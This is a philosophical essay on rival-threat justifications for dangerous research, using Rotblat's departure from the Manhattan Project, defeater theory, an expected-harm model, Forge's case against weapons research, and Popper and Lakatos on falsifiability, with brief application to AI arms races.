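# Hazardous research justified by a rival threat, and whether its builders must say in advance what would void the justification

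## Building something dangerous because a rival might

Joseph Rotblat was a Polish physicist who worked on the atomic bomb during the Second World War because he feared that Germany would build one first. He left when he learned that Germany had given up its project. His case raises the question of whether people who build something dangerous only because a rival might must say in advance what evidence would remove that reason. Here, "the builder" means whoever does such work, whether a person, a team, a company or a state.

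Rotblat thought of a bomb in Poland early in 1939, when his experiments showed that a uranium atom releases neutrons as it splits. Those neutrons could split further atoms in a chain reaction that he calculated would take less than a microsecond. He thought scientists should not work on weapons and tried to forget the idea. But much of the work on fission came from Germany, and German physicists might not share his scruples. In August he consulted his old professor, Ludwik Wertenstein, who found no mistake in the physics. Wertenstein said he would not do such work himself but left the decision to Rotblat's conscience. Germany overran Poland the next month, and Rotblat decided to work on the bomb. He explained in the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat* that he wanted the Allies to have a bomb so that nobody would use one, because he believed Hitler would hold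 back if Britain could retaliate. He began experiments in James Chadwick's department at Liverpool, and early in 1944 he followed Chadwick to Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme.

In *Leaving the bomb project*, an essay for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Rotblat (1985) explained for the first time why he left the Manhattan Project. The best-known passage, which an American nuclear museum reprints with the later part of the essay as *Rotblat Account*, describes a dinner in March 1944 at the Chadwicks' house, where Rotblat was lodging. General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the project, remarked at the dinner that "the real purpose in making the bomb was to subdue the Soviets". Rotblat had thought he was working to prevent a Nazi victory. The Soviet Union was then an ally, and thousands of Russians were dying every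 day on the Eastern Front.

Rotblat published the remark four decades after the dinner and warned readers not to rely on its exact wording. He told the story again to the historian Martin Sherwin in 1989, and in that version, recorded in the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Groves presented the Soviets as one target of the project rather than the real one. The difference matters because, if the bomb was really for the Soviets, the German threat had never justified the project in Groves's eyes, and no news from Germany could have ended it. If Groves had several purposes, the project lost one of them in 1944 and kept the rest.

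The remark shocked Rotblat, but he stayed for nine more months. He had suspected since his arrival that Germany could not be close to a bomb, because the Americans were taking so long even with their industry intact. He kept working because he could not rule out a German short cut. In October 1944 Chadwick told him that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. Rotblat asked to go home and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

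The head of security at Los Alamos forbade Joseph Rotblat to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed on a cover story, that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. He later said the story was partly true. He also warned at the start of his 1985 essay that he had left out personal matters, and that leaving them out didn't mean they were unimportant. So the usual account, that he joined for one reason and left when it no longer held, may be a little too simple.

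### Why the others stayed

Most of the scientists who had started the work shared Rotblat's motive and could also see that Germany was losing the war. Rotblat learned their reasons for staying from conversations before and after he left. The most common reason was curiosity. They wanted to find out whether the calculations would come true, and they meant to debate the bomb's use only after the July 1945 test at Alamogordo. Others accepted that the bomb would save American lives by quickly ending the war with Japan, and they put off their worries until peacetime. Some agreed that the project should have stopped once Germany dropped out, but feared for their careers if they took a stand alone. Rotblat counted all these people as the minority with a social conscience, and he thought the majority were content to let somebody else decide what became of their work.

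Rotblat is hardly a neutral witness to the motives of the scientists who stayed. Some of them also lacked his information. Wilkie and Connor, who interviewed him for *The Independent* after he won the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, wrote that he left when he and the other atomic scientists knew that Germany could never have the weapon. That looks too strong for the winter of 1944, because Chadwick had passed Rotblat intelligence that his colleagues did not see, and security officers made sure he did not tell them why he was leaving. By May 1945, however, Germany had surrendered, and everyone at Los Alamos knew it.

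Of the reasons on Rotblat's list, only the argument about Japan could justify continuing the work. Curiosity and ambition explain why people stayed, but they don't show that staying was right. The argument about Japan was also new, because it concerned how to finish a war, whereas the original argument concerned how to keep a weapon out of use. Glenn Seaborg, a chemist on the project, told the Academy of Achievement that once Germany had surrendered and the bomb looked certain to work, the question arose whether to use it on Japan. He belonged to a committee of scientists who urged a demonstration on an uninhabited island instead. In his account, these scientists had serious doubts about where to explode the bomb, but he does not mention any question of whether to go on making it.

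Edward Teller, later a leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, shifted the justification from one rival to another. In an interview with the Academy of Achievement, he recalled that the scientists had feared the Nazis, then described their achievement as getting the United States to the bomb before the Soviet Union. Richard Feynman, then a young theorist at Los Alamos, named no second rival. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, the transcript of a 1981 BBC interview, he recalled that he had joined because the Germans were a danger and that he never thought to reconsider when Germany lost, a failure he called immoral.

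Rotblat was wary of being cast as a hero. Forty years later, he could not guarantee that he would act differently in a similar situation. He was not an absolute pacifist, and he had seen how quickly people abandon their moral ideas once a war begins. His remedy was to prevent wars. He did not propose that scientists decide before joining a project what would make them leave.

### The condition nobody had stated

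Rotblat describes months of torment over whether to begin the work, but his accounts mention no comparable effort to decide what would make him stop. His reason for the work might have lapsed in January 1944, when he saw how unlikely a German bomb was; in March, when Groves told him that the bomb had another purpose; or in October, when Chadwick brought the news from intelligence. Rotblat chose October, which was reasonable, but he seems to have made that choice only when the news came, not before he began the work.

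The project had no clearer condition for stopping. The closest its founding British document came to one was a remark by the MAUD Committee (1941), the scientific body that judged a uranium bomb to be feasible. The committee wrote that even if the war ended before the bombs were ready, the effort would not be wasted, "except in the unlikely event of complete disarmament", because no nation would risk being without such a weapon. Strictly, this is a remark about wasted effort, not a promise to stop. Read as a promise, it sets a condition that almost no evidence could meet. It also treats every nation, not just Germany, as a rival that justifies the bomb, and it does so three years before the dinner with Groves. A physicist who wanted to deter Hitler could therefore work for years beside officials who wanted the weapon for use against any rival. Neither side had occasion to notice the difference,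 because neither had said what would end its interest in the bomb.

An advance statement of what would void the justification, made before the evidence arrived, would have given them that occasion. It is an open question whether builders owe anyone such a statement. They might owe it to the colleagues who join because of the stated reason, the public that pays, the people whom the product endangers, and perhaps the rival. It is also unclear how exact the statement must be. "We will stop when Germany is no longer a threat" is too vague, because Rotblat could have signed it in 1939 and still faced the same choice between January, March and October.

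### Conditional justifications and what defeats them

Rotblat's argument for going to Los Alamos was a rival-threat justification, the claim that work otherwise too dangerous to do is permissible because a rival would do it first or do worse with it. It is one kind of conditional justification, which holds only while certain facts are true. For example, a driver may run a red light to get a bleeding passenger to hospital, but not on the way home.

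Anyone who calls the work "otherwise too dangerous" concedes that there is a standing reason against it, which the threat overrides. The philosopher David Ross called obligations that can be overridden in this way prima facie obligations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains, such an obligation gives a person good but not conclusive grounds for thinking that they ought to fulfil it. Rotblat felt one in 1939, when he thought that scientists should not make weapons of mass destruction. The German threat outweighed that obligation without abolishing it. If the threat disappears, the obligation returns at full strength without any new argument against the bomb, and whoever wants to carry on has to justify doing so.

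A defeater is a fact or piece of evidence that removes the support a reason gave. A rival threat can end well before the builders have evidence that it has. Germany had abandoned its bomb project long before the news reached Rotblat. In the meantime his justification depended on something that was no longer true, but he had no way of knowing that, and it would be harsh to blame him for continuing to work. Philosophers use the idea of a defeater mostly for evidence and belief. Much of what people reasonably believe rests on grounds that fall short of proof, and further information can undermine those grounds without showing that they were ever foolish. McGrath points out in *Undercutting Defeat* that a person who loses a justification in this way still has the old ground, but it no longer supports the belief. In late 1944 it was still true that German physicists had done much of the early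 work on fission, but that was no longer a reason to expect a German bomb.

Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, distinguished two ways a reason can be defeated. Suppose P is a reason for believing Q, though not a conclusive one. A rebutting defeater is a reason for denying Q. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the connection between them, namely that P would be true only if Q were. Pollock's example is an object that looks red, which is a reason to believe it is red. If the person who painted it says the paint was white, that is a rebutting defeater. If it turns out that red lamps are shining on it, that is an undercutting defeater. Red things also look red under red light, so the object may still be red, but its look is no longer evidence of its colour.

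The bomb project supplies examples of both kinds. Chadwick's news of October 1944 was a rebutting defeater because it was a reason to believe that Germany was not building a bomb. An undercutting defeater came in 1941 and concerned heavy water, a form of water with a heavier kind of hydrogen, which Germany was taking great trouble to obtain. The MAUD Committee at first thought that heavy water might be very important to its own work, and on that assumption Germany's efforts pointed to a German bomb. The committee then concluded that heavy water was useful only for processes without immediate value in war. This made Germany's interest in heavy water poor evidence of a bomb project, though it did not show that Germany had none. The committee remained concerned because it thought that its own method would occur to any capable physicist.

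The undercutting defeater was itself vulnerable, because a heavy-water reactor can turn uranium into plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. On the simplest version of Pollock's theory, a reason regains its force once each of its defeaters is defeated by something that is itself undefeated. Later evidence about a rival can therefore restore a justification that earlier evidence had voided.

The distinction also applies to rival-threat justifications, which are reasons for acting and not just for believing. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy holds that some facts outweigh a reason for action while others disable it, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares with Pollock's. Rotblat later found a disabling fact in his own case. In a passage of his 1985 essay reproduced by the blogger Miller, he wrote that deterrence would not have worked on Hitler, who would very likely have ordered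 the destruction of London from his bunker whatever the retaliation. If that is right, a German bomb project was no reason to build a deterrent, even while the project was under way. So a builder who promises only to stop if the rival stops has covered the rebutting case but not facts that would disable the justification while the rival continues.

### Stopping, checking and stating

Three duties are easy to confuse here: to stop when the reason for the work is gone, to keep checking whether it is gone, and to say in advance what would show that it is gone. The dispute is over the third duty.

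The people at Los Alamos show that a builder can meet one of these duties without meeting the others. The scientists who thought the project should end, but stayed for the sake of their careers, failed to stop. Feynman failed to check, so he never considered stopping. Rotblat checked and stopped without having made an advance statement. A builder might also publish exact conditions and then never check whether they had come about, or check and carry on regardless.

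The duty to state needs its own argument, because it does not follow from the other two. Builders who must stop when their reason fails have to recognise the failure, but people can often recognise a defeater that they would never have thought to list. Somebody who learns about the red lamps sees at once that they matter, without having listed misleading lights beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about scientific laws that allow exceptions: nobody can write down all the exceptions, because some have not yet turned up and may be beyond anyone's imagination. A duty to state should therefore not demand a complete list.

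## What a rival-threat justification claims, and what would defeat each claim

A builder who cannot list every possible defeater can still list the claims that its justification depends on and say what would count against each. A rival-threat justification makes five:

- The rival is trying to build the dangerous thing and could succeed.
- The rival's success would be worse than the builder's.
- The builder's work lowers that danger.
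- No less dangerous means would do.
- The danger averted exceeds the danger added, including any speeding up of the rival.

The builder believes each claim on some evidence, so each can be defeated either by evidence that it is false (a rebutting defeater) or by reason to doubt that the builder's evidence supports it (an undercutting defeater). Either kind is enough to void the justification until the builder finds better evidence.

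### The five claims

Inspectors rebut the claim that the rival is trying if they find that it has closed its laboratory and moved its specialists to other work. An engineer rebuts the claim that the rival could succeed by showing that it cannot obtain an essential material. If the builder learns that its informant invented the reports, that is an undercutting defeater, because it discredits the evidence but the rival may still be trying.

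Builders often make a wider claim, which is harder to defeat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a state, usually the United States, should race to build artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. One assumption behind this view is that another actor is racing or is likely to. If no other actor plans to build such AI rapidly, there is no urgent need to race. But a closed laboratory shows only that the rival is not racing now. A builder that relies on what the rival is likely to do later has to say how likely and how soon, or its justification will be as hard to defeat as the MAUD Committee's.

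The claim that the rival's success would be worse compares the rival with the builder, so evidence about either can defeat it. Rotblat learned nothing about Germany from Groves's remark at dinner, but it gave him a reason to think less well of an American success. In the case of AI, the comparison usually depends on the idea that the first to succeed gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* points out that losing the race is much less frightening without such an advantage. Evidence that several states had reached the same capability within months of each other, and that none could dominate the rest, would therefore rebut the claim. An undercutting defeater would be the discovery that the captured plan of conquest on which the builder had based its view of the rival was a staff exercise.

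Being first does not by itself make anyone safer. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that the winner of a race to artificial general intelligence must also stop the others from continuing, or they will obtain it as well. So a builder who claims to lower the danger has to say how. Rotblat's answer was deterrence. Other builders might hope to defend themselves against the rival's weapon, or to use their lead to force the rival to stop. If the rival learns of the lead and carries on, this rebuts the claim that the lead would stop it. A builder may trust deterrence because of how past leaders behaved. Learning that the rival's leader would not be restrained by the threat of retaliation, as Rotblat later believed of Hitler, undercuts that trust.

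The claim that no less dangerous means would work is the easiest to assume without checking. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) makes necessity, along with moral effect and proportionality, a test of whether and how a state should develop such a technology. A rival rebuts the claim of necessity if it accepts an agreement and lets inspectors verify it. If the builder's only evidence that an agreement was impossible is that nobody had reached one, then learning that nobody had proposed one undercuts the claim, because failing to find an alternative is weak evidence when nobody has looked for one.

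Finally, the danger averted has to exceed the danger added, which includes accidents, misuse and the rival's response. Roff (2015), in *Lethal autonomous weapons and jus ad bellum proportionality*, argued that the response can be decisive. In her view, even a defensive war against an unjust aggressor would be wrong if fought with autonomous weapons, partly because using them would probably start an arms race and spread them to other states. Documents showing that the rival doubled its budget because it had heard of the builder's project would rebut the claim if the increase was large enough to cancel the gain. Evidence that the builder's low estimate of accidents came from tests under unrealistically easy conditions would undercut the estimate without showing that the true figure is high.

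The claims can also conflict. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, also imply that the race is extremely dangerous. Such a system would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when its makers are, in theory, most likely to lose control of it. So a builder that cites rapid growth to show how bad a rival's victory would be has to assume the same growth when it estimates the danger of its own work. The paper also argues that racing creates a serious risk of war with other great powers unless they do not know what is at stake, do not know about the project, or think they can win the race. The last condition requires a close race, which the builder might lose.

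Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, revised his earlier theory to allow that a defeater too weak to overturn a conclusion can still weaken it, and that in some cases several such defeaters can together overturn it. A missed delivery of materials, the departure of a leading scientist and a cut in funds might each be consistent with a serious rival project. A builder that considers each separately and dismisses it as insufficient could miss the point at which its justification failed.

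### A worked example

Suppose the rival has a 40% chance of succeeding first without the builder's work and a 15% chance with it, and that a rival success would cause 100 units of harm. The work then lowers the expected harm from the rival by 25 units, from 40 to 15. But the work also adds 10 units of expected harm from accidents, misuse and any other effects of the builder's own success. It still passes, because it reduces total expected harm by 15 units.

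In general, if *p* is the rival's chance without the work, *q* its chance with the work, *L* the cost of a rival success and *h* the harm that the work adds, the work passes when

(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *h*.

News about the rival will mostly change *p*, and its effect on the justification depends on how *q* changes with *p*. In the example, the work removes 25 of the rival's 40 percentage points, or 62.5%. If it always cuts the rival's chance by that proportion, the gain is 0.625 × *p* × 100, which exceeds 10 only when *p* is above 16%.

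So the justification can fail even if the rival does not give up. If the rival's unaided chance of success falls from 40% to 15%, the work prevents a little over 9 units of expected harm and adds 10. The builder should not begin, even though the rival might still succeed. A builder that promised to stop only when the rival stopped would therefore be using the wrong condition, even by its own figures.

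The 16% threshold assumes that the work reduces the rival's chance by a fixed proportion. If the work instead removes a fixed 25 percentage points, or the rival's whole chance when that is smaller, the threshold is 10%. To state a threshold, a builder therefore needs a view about how its work impedes the rival, as well as how much it does so today.

So far the example has left out the rival's reaction. Suppose the work also spurs the rival on, adding *s* percentage points to the rival's chance, and then cuts the total by 62.5%, as before. The rival is left with 37.5% of *p* + *s*, so by the formula the work passes only when *p* is above 16% plus 0.6 × *s*. The threshold is 22% if the work adds 10 points and 28% if it adds 20. If it adds 40, the threshold reaches 40%, and the original case only breaks even.

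A spur also makes the evidence harder to read. Once the rival has reacted, the builder's analysts can observe only the rival's current effort, which includes that reaction. Suppose they estimate that the rival would have a 45% chance if nothing impeded it, and 20 of those points are a reaction to the builder. Without the reaction, the chance is 25%, which is below the threshold of 28%, so the work fails. Analysts who overlooked the reaction would compare 45% with 16%, conclude that the work passed easily, and so treat an effect of the builder's work as a reason for doing it.

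Passing this test does not show that the work is necessary. An agreement might lower the rival's chance only to 20% but add only 2 units of harm, leaving a surplus of 18 units compared with the work's 15. The work would then fail the requirement that no less dangerous means would do, even though it averts more danger than it adds.

### What the sums leave out

The example is simpler than a real case, because nobody gives the builder a figure of 40%, and a threshold of 16% is of little use to someone who cannot tell a 10% chance from a 30% chance. The uncertainty is greater for advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) concludes that its effects on international relations are very hard to predict, because uncertainty about the technology interacts with uncertainty about how societies will respond. The paper compares people who speculate about whether superintelligence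 could disarm a nuclear deterrent to gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them. That may be a little too pessimistic about the nearer steps. But if it is right about the later ones, it is a reason to doubt precise estimates on both sides, including the estimate that racing would be a disaster.

The sums describe the decision to begin, and the threshold changes once the builder has incurred some of the losses. They also don't account for who bears the harm. Ten units of harm to volunteers in the laboratory count the same as ten to a town downwind whose residents nobody consulted.

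More fundamentally, the sums treat harm that the builder causes as equal to harm that it fails to prevent. Many people think that causing harm is worse. The model can reflect this by giving extra weight to the 10 units of harm that the work adds. At a weight of 2.5 they cancel the gain of 25, and at any higher weight the work is no longer justified. But some moral constraints do not work like weights. If it is wrong to test a weapon on prisoners, it does not become right when the rival's chance rises from 40% to 60%. A builder that accepts such a constraint has a condition for stopping that applies whatever the rival does.

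### Justifications with more than one ground

Builders often have several reasons for the same work. Whether losing one matters depends on how the reasons fit together. Theorists of argument call premises linked when they support a conclusion jointly, and convergent when they support it separately. In *The TRUE Test of Linkage*, Vorobej (1994) proposed that an argument is linked if it has at least one premise whose removal would reduce its support from conclusive to partial or from partial to none. In a convergent argument, no single loss has that effect. His example of separate reasons is an argument for buying a car because it is cheaper than its competitors, rides better, has a better warranty and is safer. If the warranty turns out to be ordinary, the other reasons still support buying the car.

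The five claims of a rival-threat justification are linked. If the rival is not trying, for example, the claim that its success would have been terrible does not help justify the work. Hitchcock, in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction* (2014), criticizes tests like Vorobej's because an argument whose premises work together may also contain a premise that contributes nothing. That criticism is fair in general, but here the builder needs all five claims to have an adequate reason to override the objection to the work.

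Whole grounds, by contrast, can be convergent, with each supporting the conclusion independently. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, a Los Alamos scientist who had wanted the bomb both to deter Germany and to end the war with Japan could concede the first ground and still defend the work on the second. According to Walton, as reported in *Linked Argumentation*, an entry by the French research laboratory ICAR, an arguer can concede one of several convergent arguments but not a premise of a linked one.

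Whether that defence succeeds depends on how much harm the work would prevent on the remaining ground. In the worked example, the work adds 10 units of harm. Once the rival gives up, the justification still holds if the work would also prevent 12 units by shortening another war, but fails if it would prevent only 6. If the rival's unaided chance has instead fallen to 10%, the work prevents 6.25 units on that ground. With the 6 units from shortening the other war, the total is 12.25, so the justification holds even though neither ground is enough alone.

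Adding up benefits this way is less controversial than adding up evidence. Hitchcock describes an unresolved dispute about whether independent arguments for the same belief reinforce each other. Pollock thought a belief is only as well justified as its strongest argument makes it. Selinger proposed a formula on which two independent arguments that each make a claim acceptable to degree 3/4 together make it acceptable to degree 7/8. If a builder requires a degree of 4/5 before acting, two such arguments that the rival is dangerous are enough on Selinger's view but not on Pollock's. The builder therefore has to decide whether it is counting two benefits of the work or two reasons to believe in one benefit.

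A builder with several grounds should say which of them would justify the work alone and which would do so only in combination. Otherwise it can respond to the loss of one ground by pointing to another, and nobody could tell whether that one was ever enough. It should also check that the grounds are independent. Someone who wants a bomb to deter both Germany and the Soviet Union has named two rivals, but evidence that such bombs do not deter would remove both grounds.

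### Forge's argument that designs outlast emergencies

Every defeater considered so far gives the builder a reason to stop, but the philosopher John Forge has argued that stopping may achieve less than builders suppose. In his 2007 article *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, Forge observed that weapons research produces designs rather than guns. People can reuse a rifle's design after the rifle itself has rusted, wherever they have the materials and skills. Forge's oldest example is the onager, a one-armed catapult that defenders used at the siege of Syracuse in 212 BCE and that enthusiasts still build. He also imagines a researcher who designs a weapon because a wicked invader threatens her country. After the emergency passes, somebody uses her design in an unjust war.

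Weapons developed to meet one threat have often outlasted it. In Galliott and Forge's *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2021), Forge accepts that Soviet factories were justified in supplying T-34 tanks to fight the Germans. But Soviet forces later used tanks of the same design to suppress the East German uprising of 1953 and the Hungarian Revolution of 1956. The atomic bomb is an even clearer case, because the Manhattan Project's implosion design, a way of detonating a nuclear bomb, is now part of the world's thermonuclear weapons, long after the fear of Germany that prompted the research ended.

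Forge argues that a builder cannot escape the problem by making only defensive weapons, because no weapon is inherently defensive. An aggressor also needs to defend itself against retaliation. When Ronald Reagan proposed a missile shield in 1983, he seemed to want protection against a Soviet first strike, but the Soviets saw a system that could intercept whatever missiles they had left after an American one. A weapon's deterrent purpose can also change. The United States kept cruise missiles to deter the Warsaw Pact, then rearmed them after the Cold War and used them in the Gulf Wars. The Soviet view of Reagan's shield is also relevant to the worked example, because a rival that cannot tell a shield from preparation for an attack has a reason to speed up.

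Forge's conclusions became stricter over time. In *The Morality of weapons research*, Forge (2004) allowed weapons research as an exception where there was a strong assurance that the results would serve only as a just means in a just cause. In 2007 he suggested that scientists do such research only under an immediate threat of aggression, keep the copyright or patent, and license the design to the state until the threat has passed. The remaining weapons should then be destroyed. By 2021 he held that all weapons research should be banned. Leveringhaus, reviewing one of his later books, summarises its thesis as being that weapons research is neither permissible nor excusable.

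The case for a complete ban rests on designers' inability to predict the harm their weapons will cause. Forge holds that providing a new means to harm is wrong unless one has good reason to believe that it will prevent at least as much harm as it causes. *Proportionality, just war theory and weapons innovation* (Forge 2009) argues that a new weapon always brings harm that nobody can determine before the war. The book chapter *The Real Costs of War* adds that the designer needs this information when she decides whether to take part, and will not have it even if the work later turns out to have been justified. Forge considers a possible exception for wars whose harm is predictable, but he thinks those are short wars fought by coalitions with overwhelming force, which have neither the need nor the time for new weapons.

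I think Forge moves too quickly from the fact that a designer cannot foresee every use to the conclusion that she cannot reasonably expect more good than harm. In the debate with Galliott, he asks for good reason to believe that a weapon will prevent at least as much harm as it causes, but then objects that no designer can be sure that every use will be justified, which is a stricter standard. The T-34 fails the stricter standard because of its use in Budapest, but it may well meet the first because it helped defeat the German army.

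Those who refuse also decide under uncertainty, since nobody could have known in advance what would happen if the Soviet Union had no such tank.

Jai Galliott, Forge's opponent in the debate, argues that if responsible designers withdraw, a less reputable manufacturer may take up the task, and repairing the results will be costly. This is a rival-threat justification on the scale of a firm. He also thinks that Forge's argument would count against designing cars, which kill people too, though we regulate their design rather than prohibit it. Forge answers that weapons are designed to kill, whereas a truck that a terrorist drives into a crowd was built to haul goods. This answer addresses the designer's responsibility, but not the possibility that a less reputable manufacturer will take over the work.

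The worked example shows that Forge's objection is much weaker when the rival is nearly certain to succeed without the builder. Suppose that the mere existence of the design will cause *D* units of long-run harm, in addition to the harms already counted, and that the builder is certain to finish it. If the rival has a 40% chance of producing the design anyway, the builder's work adds 60% of *D* in expected harm. The work had 15 units to spare, so it now fails if *D* is more than 25. If the rival's unaided chance were 90%, the work would have about 46 units to spare and would add only 10% of *D*, so it would fail only if *D* were more than about 460.

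Forge would reject this calculation because he thinks failing to prevent harm is not blameworthy, so a designer who refuses is not to blame for what the rival does next. Galliott thinks that people with the power to reduce a danger can have a duty to do so. This is the main source of their disagreement about weapons research, and the durability of designs does not settle it. Anyone who shares both Forge's view of refusal and his demand for assurance should never start the work, but others can accept everything he says about catapults and tanks and still think that a sufficiently likely and dangerous rival justifies it.

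Forge does establish, on either view, that a defeater can come too late to undo much of the harm. News that the rival has stopped is most useful while the design is unfinished. Chadwick's news came nine months before the test at Alamogordo, early enough that a halt might have left part of the work undone. After the test, a halt could have prevented the bombs' use and further production, but not the spread of what the builders had learned. Forge's licensing scheme has the same weakness, because a state that destroys its weapons when the threat has passed still has people who know how to make them. A builder that intends to stop if the rival does must therefore look for evidence that the rival has stopped before it finishes the design.

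## What science asks of a claim that might be false

Looking for evidence that the rival has stopped is useful only if some result would convince the builder that it has. Similarly, philosophers of science have long argued about how to distinguish a theory that its supporters have tested from one they would keep whatever happened.

Karl Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, traced his answer to Vienna in 1919, when he was a student interested in Einstein's physics, Marx's theory of history, and the psychology of Freud and Alfred Adler. Popper helped Adler with social work among children. Adler explained much of people's behaviour by feelings of inferiority. When Popper once described a case that did not seem to fit this theory, Adler easily explained it by inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure, and Adler cited his "thousandfold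 experience". Popper replied that he supposed this experience now included one more case.

Popper objected that Adler used his theory to interpret each case and then counted the case as further support for it. Popper imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life trying to save the child. An Adlerian can say that both men felt inferior, and that the first needed to prove he dared to commit a crime and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. If the theory fits whatever a man does, his actions are not evidence for it.

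Einstein took a risk that Adler did not. His theory of gravitation implied that the sun bends passing light, so stars that appear close to the sun should seem shifted slightly away from it. The sun's glare normally hides those stars, but astronomers can photograph them during an eclipse and compare the picture with one of the same stars at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. Photographs showing no shift would have refuted the theory, and everybody before Einstein would have expected that result. Popper admitted that this slightly oversimplifies the history, because the older physics predicts about half the shift under one assumption about light.

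Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if it could conflict with some conceivable observation, and that the more a theory rules out, the better it is. Supporters can always rescue a refuted theory by reinterpreting it or by changing one of the auxiliary assumptions that connect it to what people observe. But he thought that doing so destroys or at least lowers the theory's scientific standing. In a footnote about psychoanalysts, he added that "criteria of refutation have to be laid down beforehand". The analysts would have to agree on which observable situations would mean that psychoanalysis itself was wrong, and he doubted that they had ever discussed this.

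"The rival may get there first" can easily become a claim of Adler's kind. If the rival's physicists publish their work, the builder can take that as a sign of progress, and if they stop, as a sign of secrecy. It can read uranium purchases as evidence that the rival wants a bomb, and a lack of purchases as evidence that the rival already has enough uranium. Any one of these readings might be right, but a builder that accepts all of them will count every report as support, so even many reports add nothing to its case.

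Popper thought that a theory no observation could refute could still be meaningful and true, and he believed that Freud and Adler had seen some things correctly. A builder may therefore be right about a rival even if no observation could refute its fear. On Popper's view, though, the builder cannot cite its intelligence reports as evidence, because it would have taken the opposite reports as support too.

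The builder may also create the evidence that seems to confirm its claim. Popper's chapter opens with a line from Trollope about a Mr Turnbull, who had predicted evil consequences and was doing his best to bring them about. Popper used the term "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the event it predicts, because the oracle's prophecy started the events that led Oedipus to kill his father. If a builder's project frightens a rival into starting its own, the rival's project does not confirm the builder's claim that the rival was already trying.

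Imre Lakatos restated Popper's ideal as a standard of honesty. In *Science as Successful Prediction*, Lakatos (1970) wrote that, for Popper, intellectual honesty consists in "specifying precisely the conditions under which one is willing to give up one's position". The duty proposed for builders is very nearly the same, but applies to a project instead of a position. Lakatos thought, however, that good scientists had never met the standard. In *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) remarked that if Popper had asked Newtonian scientists what would make them abandon Newton, some would have been as nonplussed as some Marxists are.

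### The misbehaving planet

In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos tells a story about a physicist who lived before Einstein. The physicist uses Newton's laws to calculate the path of a newly discovered planet, but the planet strays from that path. He suggests that an unknown second planet is pulling the first one off course, rather than concluding that Newton was wrong, and calculates the second planet's mass and orbit. It is too small for any existing telescope to detect, so an astronomer applies for a grant and spends three years building a bigger one.

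The new telescope does not show the second planet. The physicist suggests that a cloud of cosmic dust is hiding it and asks for money to send up a satellite. The satellite finds no cloud, so he suggests that a magnetic field disturbed its instruments. A second satellite finds no field. Nobody regards Newton's theory as refuted, and either somebody thinks of another auxiliary assumption or everybody forgets the affair.

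Newtonians would have celebrated a successful search as a victory, but the failed searches don't count against Newton's theory, because it predicts a planet's position only on the condition that nothing else is disturbing the planet. Philosophers call this condition a *ceteris paribus* ("other things being equal") clause. Nobody can observe that nothing else is at work anywhere in the universe. A failed prediction therefore shows that either the theory or the clause is false, but not which, and a physicist can always keep the theory by changing the clause.

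Reliance on instruments adds to the difficulty of refuting a theory. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) imagines astronomers testing a theory of gravity by tracking distant bodies with a radio telescope. Their measurements depend on a theory of how radio telescopes work, so a physicist who dislikes the result can blame that theory instead. Lakatos concluded that no theory forbids any state of affairs that can be specified in advance, and that experiments can show only that several theories, taken together, are inconsistent.

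Real astronomers have behaved like the physicist in the story, sometimes rightly. If the Earth travels round the sun, the nearer stars should seem to shift during the year against the more distant ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts, nobody observed such a shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. Astronomers kept the theory anyway, and in 1838 their instruments became good enough to detect the shift. They also kept Newton's theory for decades, although it could not explain a drift in Mercury's orbit without another large body nearby. No such body existed, and explaining the drift required Einstein's theory. Astronomers responded similarly in both cases, and they could not have known from the failed predictions alone that they were right about Copernicus and wrong about Newton.

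All this is a problem for anyone who wants builders to name the observation that would make them stop. A builder might promise to stop if inspectors found no bomb factory in the rival's territory. If they found none, the builder could then suggest, without breaking any rule of logic, that the factory was underground.

But Lakatos's argument shows less than he claimed. Even if a theory rules out nothing by itself, it rules out a good deal when combined with definite assumptions, and the physicist in the story supplies them. He says where the second planet is and how heavy it is, so observations with a telescope can prove him wrong about that. A builder can do the same by stating what it assumes about the inspectors, for example that they would probably find an underground factory if there was one. It could still abandon that assumption later, but everyone would see that it had done so.

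### Repairs that predict something new

Lakatos thought there were limits on how scientists may repair a theory. He proposed judging a whole series of theories, each of which repairs the one before. The series is theoretically progressive if each new version predicts some fact that nobody would have expected from the old one, and empirically progressive if some of those predictions also come true. Lakatos calls a series progressive if it passes both tests and degenerating otherwise.

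Lakatos's favourite example of success is Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out from a short stretch of the comet's path that it would return, and it did, after he and Newton had both died. Marxism, his favourite example of failure, predicted that the first socialist revolution would happen in the most industrially advanced society. Marxists explained why it happened in Russia only after the fact, and in his view none of their explanations led to a surprising prediction that came true.

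The physicist whose planet strays from its predicted path does badly on this test. Each of his repairs predicts something new (a planet, a cloud and a magnetic field), so his series is theoretically progressive. But nobody finds any of these things, so the series as a whole is degenerating.

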